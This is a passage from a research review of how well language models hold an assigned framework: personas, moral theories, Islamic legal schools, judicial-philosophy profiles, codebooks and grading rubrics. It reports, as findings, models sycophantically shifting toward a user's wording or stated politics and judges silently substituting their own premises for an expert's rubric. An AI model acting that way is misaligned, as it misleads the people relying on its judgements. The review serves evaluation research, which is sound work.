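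A model may also refuse to adopt a persona on the ground that its combination of traits is contradictory, as *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes.

One problem is that group labels summarize opinions poorly. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) grouped survey respondents by their answers instead of by party, race or age, and found a mixture of demographic groups in every cluster. Steering models with these opinion-based personas improved results by 57% to 77% over the best alternatives they tried. Their method trains a small extra network to produce the steering input, so a user couldn't apply it by writing a better label.

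### Identities and moral theories

A role can also imply no particular viewpoint. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, one-sentence system prompts such as "You are a philosopher." and "You are a tax accountant." They then had the models answer a questionnaire on "primal beliefs", very general beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The prompts barely changed the answers, but philosophers and tax accountants can think the world is either safe or dangerous, so the prompts gave the models no position to hold.

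The same sentences had more effect on a second questionnaire, which offered 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and authority. The sentence about a philosopher moved answers toward the view that reality is spiritual, and the one about a tax accountant moved them toward hierarchical authority. The sentence about a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed answers on the most positions. These changes seem to reflect assumptions about what such people are usually like.

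Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closer to assigning a framework with a 171-word prompt that set out the contemplative principles of mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. The prompt moved more than half of the 119 positions, and the largest shifts agreed with its outlook, such as greater support for the ideas that truth is relative and nature is conscious. This suggests that stating a framework's premises can shift answers much more than naming a role does. Bianchi and colleagues found little benefit from adding nine positions to a label, but they used mostly older and smaller models, and a position on gun control implies less about other questions than a general principle does. Neither experiment established how a real adherent would answer, so the size of the shifts doesn't show how faithful they were.

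Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradictions in up to 78% of cases when models reasoned within one moral theory. They covered deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (which judges acts by their effects on well-being) and virtue ethics (which focuses on the character of the person acting). For each theory, they wrote three versions of a prompt about each of four scenarios and gave them to three open models. They translated the replies into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions.

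The 78% is seven pairs out of nine, all from a single scenario about lying to a dying mother with dementia. Over all four scenarios, the scores for each model imply contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. (The overall averages that Nokhiz and colleagues give for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are somewhat higher than these scores imply.)

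More importantly, the prompts never told the models to reason as deontologists or utilitarians. Each presented an argument in the style of a theory and then asked, "Is this morally correct?" Even arguments in the style of the same theory conflicted. One deontological argument was that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another was that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. In the published examples, Llama 3.1 8B responded to both that the question is complex and depends on several considerations. The experiment shows that rewording an argument can change a small model's response to it, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep to an assigned moral theory.

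### Schools of Islamic law

Religious law is a better test because a school's rulings are on record. Sunni Islam has four major schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which Sunni tradition recognises as equally valid. They often agree but sometimes rule differently on the same act. A request for the Maliki ruling therefore has a definite answer, even if a model would cite another school by default.

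Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, wrote 820 multiple-choice questions that name a school. One asks for the Shafi'i position on performing the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that it is an obligation on the community as a whole, and the wrong options include the Maliki ruling (recommended) and the Hanbali one (an obligation on each individual). Another 800 questions name no school and offer one correct ruling from each school, so a model's choices show which school it defaults to. This default differed among the 26 models they tested.

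Comparing answers to the two sets of questions could help separate drift from ignorance. If a model that favours Hanafi rulings by default also gives them when asked for Maliki ones, it is probably drifting. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the other schools, it probably doesn't know the Maliki rulings. But Abdelaal and colleagues scored the two sets separately. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.8% over the whole benchmark, which also covers the Quran and the recorded sayings of Muhammad, so ignorance may no longer be much of a problem for the strongest models.

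Scores on an earlier test were far lower. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) introduced 960 questions and answers about the same four schools. According to *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), the best model on this earlier test, GPT-4o, got 46% right in English and 28% in Arabic, and did better on Hanafi rulings (56%) than on Maliki ones (37%), probably because of its training data. But Abdelaal and colleagues point out that a single language model generated the reference answers, so a low score may partly reflect that model's mistakes. The questions on both tests are also about established rulings, which a model can recall without reasoning about a new case as a jurist of the school would.

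There seems to be no comparable test for traditional medicine. *From Metaphor to Mechanism* (2025) states in its introduction that models handle Western biomedical terms better than the metaphors of traditional Chinese medicine, such as "liver fire flaring up". This claim is about comprehension and doesn't establish whether a model told to diagnose in the traditional way would revert to biomedicine.

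### Taking a side

An instruction can also name a conclusion instead of a school of thought. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's belief on one of ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and told them to focus either on evidence that supported it or on evidence that challenged it. A yes-or-no question about the topic came next in the prompt. Because the prompts came in opposing pairs, a model that ignored the instruction and always gave the same answer would still match the instruction half of the time.

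Gemini 3 Pro complied 84% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. If we assume that the models always complied when the instruction agreed with their default view, Gemini followed about 67% of the instructions that went against its default, and Claude about 17%. Having models reason for longer, where they allowed it, made no systematic difference. Some answers were inventive, such as those that used spherical or hyperbolic geometry to justify denying that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

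Claude's low figure may not be a failure, though. The prompt contained a request for evidence for one side, followed by the question in its ordinary form, with no instruction to answer from that side. A model could reasonably list the requested evidence and then give its own answer.

Adas and colleagues found that hedging never exceeded 11% of answers, but their prompts demanded a "yes" or "no". In free writing, hedging can be a model's default. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used neutrally worded prompts to have six models write about 107 political issues in the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them. If such a model is told to argue for one side but concludes that both have good points, it has returned to its default view, so the hedge is drift in the full sense.

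Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that prompting changed models' stances on some political issues, but that no technique they tried changed them on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. A single adherence score for each model would hide this variation between issues. Grok-3-mini's stances changed the least and Mistral 7B's the most.

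### Easy to move and hard to hold

Models that resist an explicit label can still be sensitive to a user's choice of words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious topics such as immigration and gun control. In one experiment they changed only the politically loaded terms, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". In another they changed the premise, so that a question about immigration mentioned either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth.

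The models' positions moved toward whichever side the wording favoured. On a five-point scale, their positions on opposing versions differed by an average of 0.74 points when the terminology changed and 1.14 when the premises changed. The second figure is harder to interpret because some of the opposing versions made different claims, and a model can consistently agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth. Changing the terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

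The researchers also told the models about the user. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved answers on a five-point scale by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B), while race, gender, age and education had little effect. Adas and colleagues found that a user's stated belief made almost no difference, but the claims they tested were often extreme or factual, and they counted only complete switches between "yes" and "no", which would miss smaller movements.

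None of these prompts assigned the model a viewpoint, so the results measure something closer to sycophancy than to adherence to an assigned view. But they help explain how a model can be easy to influence and still be bad at holding a position.

First, the shifts are small compared with the distance to most minority frameworks. Relative to neutral survey questions, wording and premises that favoured one side (broadly the liberal one) moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and those that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23. If a framework's answer were two points from the default, these shifts would give adherence scores of 0.37 and 0.12. Shifts of this size would concern someone checking a model for political neutrality, but they are far too small for someone who wants it to reason faithfully within Austrian economics.

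Second, the sensitivity to wording that helps a model adopt an assigned framework can also lead it away from that framework. A user might tell a model to reason as an Austrian economist and then ask, "What should the government do to protect families from the recession?" The question presupposes that the government should do something. A model that readily adopts a question's premises will tend to adopt this one, and later questions may introduce more.

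To hold a framework, a model has to follow the instruction that assigns it and be influenced little by the wording of what comes after. Llama 3.3 70B failed the first requirement, since it hardly responded to the political examples in English. GPT-5 mini and nano did better than most. Their answers shifted when they were given a label and kept leaning the same way when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions. But those questions were neutrally worded, and nobody appears to have assigned a model a viewpoint and then questioned it in the vocabulary of that viewpoint's opponents.

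## Reasoning from a dissenting judge's legal philosophy

A written profile can describe a framework in much more detail than a label like "conservative". Lawyers routinely build informal profiles of judges, reading their past opinions to predict how they will decide the next case. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) bases a test, LePhilBench, on this practice. Half of the test's predictions concern a judge who disagreed with the court's decision, so it comes close to directly testing reasoning within a minority framework.

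### How the test works

The US Supreme Court decides cases by majority vote. One justice in the majority usually writes the opinion of the Court, and those who disagree can write a dissent. Zheng and colleagues collected 489 cases from 2005 to 2025 that had exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. They chose 110 of these as test cases by taking the most recent majority opinions and dissents by each of eleven justices. For each case, the model receives a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question on which the two opinion writers disagreed.

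A law professor helped design fourteen dimensions on which judges differ.

| Subject | Scored −1 | Scored +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Law and morality | Valid law must reflect moral principles | Validity comes from proper authority and procedure |
| Politics | Conservatism | Liberalism |
| Equality | Treat everyone the same | Correct for structural disadvantage |
| Basis for decisions | Strict legal rules | Practical consequences |
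| Role of judges | Restraint | Activism |
| Justice | Fair procedures | Just outcomes |
| Government power | Scepticism | Deference |
| Precedent | Follow it | Revise it as conditions change |
| Reading a law | By its text | By its purpose |
| The constitution | Fixed original meaning | Evolving meaning |
| Aim of the law | Freedom from interference | Social order and welfare |
| Majorities | Reflect their will | Protect minorities against them |
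| Individual rights | Nearly absolute | Balanced against public interests |
| Legal meaning | Uniform | Open to several readings |

To build a justice's profile, a language model reads the opinions that the justice wrote before the case in question. It labels each opinion −1 or +1 on every dimension, or 0 if the tendency is unclear. The profile is the average of the nonzero labels on each dimension. If seven of a justice's ten earlier opinions relied on a law's text (−1), two relied on its purpose (+1) and one was unclear (0), the justice's score for how to read a law would be (−7 + 2) ÷ 9, or −0.56.

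The model being tested receives the facts, the question and the fourteen scores, and predicts the justice's answer. Zheng and colleagues withheld the justice's name because a model that saw it could recall how that justice had voted. They also withheld which side the justice took. As a control, they had each model answer the same questions with no profile.

### What the models answered

With no profile, the ten models gave the Court's answer in 90.9% of cases on average. When given a profile of the philosophy of a justice in the majority, they gave that justice's answer 82.9% of the time. When given the dissenter's profile, they gave the dissenter's answer only 40.6% of the time, so they usually predicted the answer that the dissenter had rejected.

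If the dissenter's actual answer counts as the framework's answer, the adherence score is (40.6 − 9.1) ÷ (100 − 9.1), or about 0.35, which means the models moved about a third of the way from their default to the dissenter's answer.

The profile's content doesn't account for all of that shift. The models chose the dissenting answer 17.1% of the time when given the profile of a justice in the majority, up from 9.1% with no profile. The extra numbers may have made their answers less stable, or some of those profiles may have pointed toward the dissent. The models chose the dissenting answer about 23 percentage points more often with a dissenting justice's profile than with a majority justice's, and that difference is the better measure of how much they used the profile's content.

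The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the dissenting answer. The adherence score is calculated from the first and third columns.

| Model | No profile | Majority justice's profile | Dissenter's profile | Adherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 7.3 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7.6 | 15.5 | 49.4 | 0.45 |
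| Claude Opus 5 | 3.3 | 18.5 | 48.8 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.9 | 25.8 | 46.1 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 13.6 | 37.3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 23.3 | 23.6 | 37.0 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.8 | 11.8 | 35.8 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.6 Luna barely used the profile, giving the dissenting answer almost as often with a majority justice's profile as with the dissenter's own. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a slightly lower adherence score than Muse Spark but distinguished the two kinds of profile better, with a difference of 42 points compared with Muse Spark's 37.

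Changing how the profile was built made little difference. Zheng and colleagues tried giving more weight to recent opinions, using only the latest one, and adding opinions that the justice had joined but not written. Profiles raised average accuracy across both kinds of justice from 50% to between 58.6% and 62.7%, depending on the method.

### Remembered verdicts

Part of the shortfall behind the score of 0.35 probably comes from the models' memory of the Court's decisions rather than from drift. The cases were decided by June 2025, before any of the models came out, and 90.9% is suspiciously high for a prediction based on a short summary. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that the leading pool of human forecasters got 76% of the Court's decisions right in the term that began in October 2024, and that a model fine-tuned on the justices' votes got 82%. Those forecasters worked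 on different cases, but they had far more information. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that models with no profile mostly recall what the Court decided.

The "default view" in this test is therefore largely a fact the model remembers, rather than its own opinion about how a case should be decided or whether a government should increase spending to end a recession.

The prompt also told the models to predict a justice's answer, using the profile "where it is legally relevant", but did not tell them to adopt the justice's philosophy. If a model remembers that the Court split six to three, an unnamed justice is twice as likely to have been in the majority as in the dissent. The model should then predict a dissent only if the profile is more than twice as probable for a dissenter as for a justice in the majority, so a model that reasoned perfectly would often stay with the Court's answer.

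The instructions also told models not to use the actual outcome, so a model that used it would be ignoring part of the prompt. The 90.9% figure suggests that this instruction had little effect.

Memory could also have inflated the results. Fourteen scores may be enough to identify a well-known justice, and a model that guessed the name might recall how that justice voted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that withholding names doesn't fully separate memory from reasoning.

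### What a profile can settle

The calculation also assumes that the dissenter's philosophy required the dissenter's vote. Coan and Surden (2025), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, note that the controversial questions reaching the Supreme Court nearly always have plausible legal arguments on both sides. Even originalists, who hold that the constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted, accept that the historical evidence is sometimes unclear. A model can't determine from a score of −0.56 for reading a law by its text how the justice will read a particular law, and two committed textualists can disagree about what that law means. Some answers counted as failures may therefore have been reasonable applications of the profile.

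Zheng and colleagues didn't ask lawyers to make the same predictions, so their paper doesn't show how much a careful reader can get from the fourteen scores. Stiglitz's figures offer a rough substitute. Legal experts correctly predicted 68% of the justices' votes in the 2002 term, and the forecasting pool correctly predicted 81% in the 2024 term. The models' average adherence score would rise from 0.35 to 0.53 if 68% were the best anyone could do on LePhilBench's dissents, and to 0.44 if the best were 81%.

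Neither ceiling is reliable. The human forecasters had an advantage over the models because they knew which justice they were predicting, and the pool could also read commentary on the cases. Their figures also cover all votes, including those in unanimous cases, and dissents may well be harder to predict.

A model might also get the right answer by inferring the justice's politics. Leaving out the dimension for conservatism and liberalism reduced the average gain in accuracy only from 11.9 to 10.1 points, and Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the other thirteen dimensions carry information of their own. They do, but much of that information may still be political, because positions on the constitution or on equality often go with being conservative or liberal. All of the fourteen dimensions except precedent improved predictions when supplied alone. This makes sense if most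 of them also give some indication of the justice's politics, but it would be surprising if each helped only in cases that depend on its particular issue.

### Recognising a philosophy and applying it

The models did much better when they only had to recognise a philosophy. Three annotators with legal training labelled all 220 opinions from the test cases, and pairs of them agreed on 69.1% of labels on average. Models agreed with the annotators almost as often. On the five dimensions where the annotators agreed most, including text versus purpose and rules versus consequences, they agreed with each other 76% to 81% of the time, and the models agreed with them 75% to 79% of the time. Models chose "unknown" more often on the questions that divided the annotators.

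Ignorance of legal philosophy therefore seems unlikely to explain the poor results on dissents. But recognition is easier than prediction, because a full opinion contains the judge's reasoning, often in the distinctive vocabulary of a school of legal thought, while the prediction task supplies a summary of the facts and some numbers. This difference in information partly explains the gap between the two results.

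In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o, now long out of date, both to predict how judges with different philosophies would decide a case and to decide it using those philosophies itself. The case was a war crimes appeal in which precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. With no philosophy assigned, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. They then had it read a classic article by the legal scholar Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies consider whether trapped explorers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would uphold the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. When told to decide the appeal itself using each philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time.

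GPT-4o appears to reason from none of the five frameworks, and its predictions may not show that it understands them either. The predicted split exactly matches the judges' verdicts in Fuller's article, where two voted to uphold the conviction, two voted to reverse it, and one abstained because he couldn't decide. GPT-4o may have copied these verdicts without applying the philosophies.

GPT-4o's answer as a legal realist is more revealing. Legal realists think that moral and practical considerations do, and sometimes should, lead judges away from the formal rules. GPT-4o used the "broader social, political, and practical implications" of the decision to justify following precedent. Posner and Saran remark that it seemed to treat a realist as someone who explains why the law is good. A realist could sincerely want to punish people who assist war crimes, so the verdict alone doesn't prove drift.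 But the reasoning, like the drifting answer in the Austrian example, adopts the school's vocabulary and keeps the default conclusion.

### Unfamiliar cases and invented profiles

Testing models on unfamiliar cases would prevent them from relying on a remembered verdict. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 an invented lawsuit over a car accident and asked it to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages, and Nebraska law, which doesn't. Some prompts placed the court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others placed it in South Dakota, whose standard, as the experiment's designers interpreted it, points to the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the answer required by the court's doctrine in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. The older GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap, as the human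 judges did.

So a model can reach opposite conclusions about the same accident when its instructions determine the answer and it has no verdict to recall. But the experiment is a much easier test of adherence than LePhilBench, because both doctrines are ordinary law and neither requires the model to defend an unpopular philosophy.

Disguising real cases is another option. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could identify what an earlier court decision had held. Replacing every case name and citation with a fictitious one lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, which suggests that the models knew many of the cases but didn't depend on recognising them. The same check on LePhilBench would be informative, but a model can recognise a famous case from its facts alone. Cases decided after a model's training ended would be safer. If adherence rose sharply on those, memory would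 explain most of the shortfall.

Testing models on new cases wouldn't stop them from guessing by politics. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

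Counterfactual profiles would address this problem, and Zheng and colleagues suggest them for future work, along with unfamiliar cases. A researcher could describe a justice who doesn't exist, such as a political liberal who reads every law strictly by its text. Researchers could also change one score at a time. In a case that depends on whether a law's wording or its purpose should prevail, reversing the score for how the justice reads laws should often change the answer, while reversing the score for how the justice views law and morality usually shouldn't. A model that relied on memory or on the justice's apparent politics would be unlikely to show that pattern. An invented profile has no real votes to check against, so lawyers would have to judge which answer it supports, and how often they agreed would provide the human ceiling that LePhilBench lacks.

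## Applying an expert's codebook or grading rubric

A written standard requires less guesswork than a profile of a judge. A *codebook* tells human or machine coders how to sort texts into categories, usually by giving each category a name, a definition and rules for difficult cases. A *rubric* lists the criteria for scoring an answer.

Experts write codebooks and rubrics because they mean something more specific than the everyday words suggest. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) compare two projects that record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that gives the same answer about a campaign rally under both codebooks is using its own default idea of a protest.

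### What agreement with human coders can't show

Researchers usually check a model by comparing its labels with those of trained human coders. This is a poor test of whether it follows the definitions, because the model may get the right label from a familiar category name alone. Suppose a codebook's definition of "protest" and the everyday meaning give the same result for 90% of news reports. A model that ignores the definition and always applies the everyday meaning correctly will agree with the coders 90% of the time. A model that follows the definition but mislabels 15% of reports will agree only 85% of the time.

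Pita (2026) writes in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement between coders is evidence of reliability but doesn't establish validity, which requires that they measure the right thing. In an experiment Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model and the humans agreed partly because both took negative words as signs of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction.

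Halterman and Keith found a more direct sign that a model may not be using definitions. They removed parts of a codebook one after another and measured how well Mistral 7B, a small open model, performed. The full codebook worked best, but the model did better with category names alone than with names and definitions together.

### Tests that separate names from definitions

Halterman and Keith propose seven tests, most of which change the codebook or the text and check whether the model's answers change as they should. Four of them need no human labels. The first checks that the model returns only categories in the codebook. The second, *definition recovery*, checks whether the model can match a definition copied from the codebook to its category. The third does the same with the codebook's examples. The fourth reverses or shuffles the entries, which shouldn't affect the answers.

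The other three tests need texts that humans have already labelled. One adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and the words "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model should reject the category only when both changes are present, and it passes only if it is right in all four combinations, with or without each change. Another test replaces the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". The last swaps the names, so each is paired with another category's definition.

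One of their codebooks, BFRS, sorts news reports from Pakistan into twelve kinds of political violence. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, neither of them a state force, and a violent political demonstration as a crowd that mobilises in response to a political event and at some point becomes violent. The table gives the correct answers for two reports from the codebook's prompt and shows what happens when the two category names are swapped.

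| Report | Original codebook | Names swapped, model follows definitions | Names swapped, model follows names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolboys demanding a student's release clash with Rangers, a state force | Demonstration | Riot | Demonstration |
| Members of two rival student federations clash, and five are wounded | Riot | Demonstration | Riot |

A model that reads the codebook's definitions and one that reads only the names give identical answers with the original codebook and opposite answers after the swap. This resembles the experiments that swapped the labels on film reviews, except that the new meaning comes from a written definition instead of a set of examples.

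Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did well at definition recovery, so they could find a definition when asked. But their answers changed when the entries were reordered, they did poorly on the elephant test, and they did worse with neutral or swapped names. Their individual mistakes look similar. A codebook for party manifestos excludes education from "WELFARE_POSITIVE", but Mistral labelled a passage supporting more education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". This ignores the exclusion and gives two labels where the task allows only one.

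The elephant test is silly, but it may be closer to real use than the swap. Experts are quite likely to keep a category's ordinary name and add an exception that nobody would guess, but they are unlikely to call a riot a demonstration.

### Richer codebooks and swapped names

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed guidance makes models follow a codebook more closely. The models classified what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories. The rules depend on details that keywords don't capture. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as "THREATEN", carrying it out as "PROTEST", and ending it after negotiations as "YIELD".

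The measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added cases and counts every category equally. More detailed guidance raised the average over four models from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a codebook that added examples and rules for boundary cases.

However, reversing the order of the entries in the richer codebook changed 21.2% of the models' answers on a subset of 312 texts. Overall accuracy only changed from 0.619 to 0.625, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. The instability is a fault, but it isn't drift, because reversing the entries shouldn't push answers toward the default view.

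Swapping the names lowered scores more. The models' scores, weighted by category size, ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 depending on the prompting method. In one case, the codebook listed the definition of a threat under the name "AID", but the model labeled the sentence "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" as "THREATEN".

He and colleagues caution that all four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that the swapped prompts still contained the old names in places. For example, the general instructions still included the rule that a "protest to request" counts as "PROTEST" after the definition of a protest had moved to another name. A model that answered "PROTEST" might have been following that rule, so the low scores can't be attributed entirely to the familiar meanings of the names.

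Neutral names had a much smaller effect. The models still scored 0.566 with short definitions and 0.519 with the richer codebook. They can evidently use definitions fairly well when the names are uninformative, but they do worse when a name conflicts with its definition.

### Which answer replaces the right one

A low score after a swap can mean either that the model kept its usual answer or that it became confused. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted these cases separately in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They moved every definition in three political codebooks to a different name, then checked whether each answer matched the definition, the original human label, or neither. The results for Mistral 7B are averages over ten rearrangements and 1,000 texts per codebook, while those for Llama 3.3 70B come from one rearrangement and 200 texts.

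| Codebook | Model | Followed the definition (%) | Kept the original label (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Party manifestos | Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |
| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

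In every codebook, both models kept the original label more often than they followed the definition. Much of Mistral's failure looks like confusion, since two thirds of its answers on two of the codebooks matched neither the original label nor the definition. On the manifestos, Llama seems to have relied almost entirely on the label names, because it did about as well with the wrong definitions as with the right ones. It kept the original label 49.5% of the time with the wrong definitions and scored only about 0.49 with the correct codebook, on a slightly different measure.

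The Pakistan results may have the same flaw as the experiment by He and colleagues. Some entries in that codebook mention other categories by name, for example to say that a clash with the police is a violent political demonstration and not a riot. Mishra and colleagues changed the name attached to each entry but not its text.

Other evidence suggests that definitions do influence models. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of toxic and harmless comments, and found that the wording of the definition changed performance more than the choice of model. Models confidently followed even unsuitable definitions. Yet most of the mistakes models made without help remained after they received the appropriate definition and some examples. A definition seems able to shift what a model counts as toxic while leaving many of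 its individual judgements unchanged.

The largest model in these swap tests is Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, and there seem to be no published results for a current frontier model. GPT-5 applied two different choice-of-law rules without error, which suggests that stronger models would do better, at least where the written rule fully determines the answer.

### Reversing a grading criterion

The equivalent test for a grader is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict reverses too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The judge graded the same answer twice, first against the original criterion and then against its reverse. Its verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of pairs when Gemma 7B had written the answers, and in 32.2% when Llama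 3.1 8B had.

These figures are weak evidence of drift because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, which the researchers then inspected by hand.

Whether the verdict should change also depends on how the criterion is reversed. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor within a day, and the reversed version requires it to recommend waiting longer. An answer that doesn't mention timing fails both, so a perfect judge would give the same verdict twice. If the reversed version only requires that the answer *not* recommend seeing a doctor within a day, a perfect judge's verdict must change.

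The pattern of failures fits the first kind of reversal better. The judge marked the answer as failing both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. It marked the answer as meeting both, which would be a contradiction under either kind of reversal, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. A judge that marked almost everything "not met" would produce similar numbers, so the test can't distinguish a strict judge from one that ignores the criterion.

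A second experiment suggests that this judge is weak in general. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Their counts imply that the judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. A judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones this poorly will fail almost any test of whether it follows a rubric.

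### When a rubric leaves the winner open

Sometimes a rubric doesn't determine a verdict, so a grader can't reach one just by following it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Reply B picks one option and is very short. The rubric has four criteria, and each reply passes two that the other fails.

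Whether A or B wins depends on how much each criterion counts. Let *x* be +1 for a criterion that only A passes and −1 for one that only B passes, and let *w* be that criterion's weight:

A's lead over B = sum of (*w* × *x*) over all criteria

If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 and the others 0.15, reply A leads by 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40. Swapping the weights gives reply B the same lead. A rubric determines which reply is better only if every weighting it allows favours the same one. This rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

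A judge that names a winner when the rubric doesn't determine one has added a premise of its own. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion* when the judge doesn't mention the premise. A default view can easily get into the results this way. The expert who wrote the rubric may believe that cost matters more than brevity, but if the rubric leaves that out, the model has to supply its own premise, and the verdict will still look like an application of the expert's rubric.

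Pan and colleagues told six open models which of two replies had won on each of five criteria and gave them a rule: choose a winner only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They also told the models not to count which reply had won more criteria. All six models were right every time when one reply was better throughout or the two were equal. When each reply had some advantage, the rule allowed no winner, but the models still named one in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases, depending on the model.

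The researchers then swapped the order of the two replies. In 577 cases a model chose the same reply both times, and it was always the one that had won more criteria. The models had fallen back on the majority rule that their instructions prohibited. This is fairly clear drift, because the framework had a definite answer ("undetermined") and the models used a familiar way of deciding instead. Most of the unsupported choices, however, depended at least partly on which reply came first.

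Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicting scores. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting replies when it had the explicit rule, even though it had to read and score the replies itself. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state its premise.

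It is hard to call those 119 verdicts drift, because the rubric had no answer for the model to drift away from, and many users who ask which reply is better want a choice. But an expert who left a priority unwritten could not know that the model had filled it in. Pan and colleagues changed the output format along with the rule, so the rule may not explain all of the difference. Even so, it is encouraging that a current model follows a rule this strict once someone states it.

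### One grader's standard

An explicit rule for combining the scores doesn't help if the model scores the criteria differently from the expert. Pan and colleagues also tested judges on 23 pairs of replies for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It applied the rule correctly each time, but to its own scores, which showed no conflict.

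They measured how much this matters for individual people, using human ratings and no language model. Each rater had compared replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also given an overall preference. The rule contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of three other raters. Using one other rater's scores was about as bad as using the average.

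The first figure is probably too high, because people who have just scored three criteria tend to give an overall verdict that matches. The second is more useful. A model that scored every criterion as a typical colleague would, and combined the scores without error, would still reach the opposite verdict from a particular rater more than a quarter of the time. Much of the difference between graders' standards evidently comes from how they interpret words like "helpful", which a rubric doesn't record.

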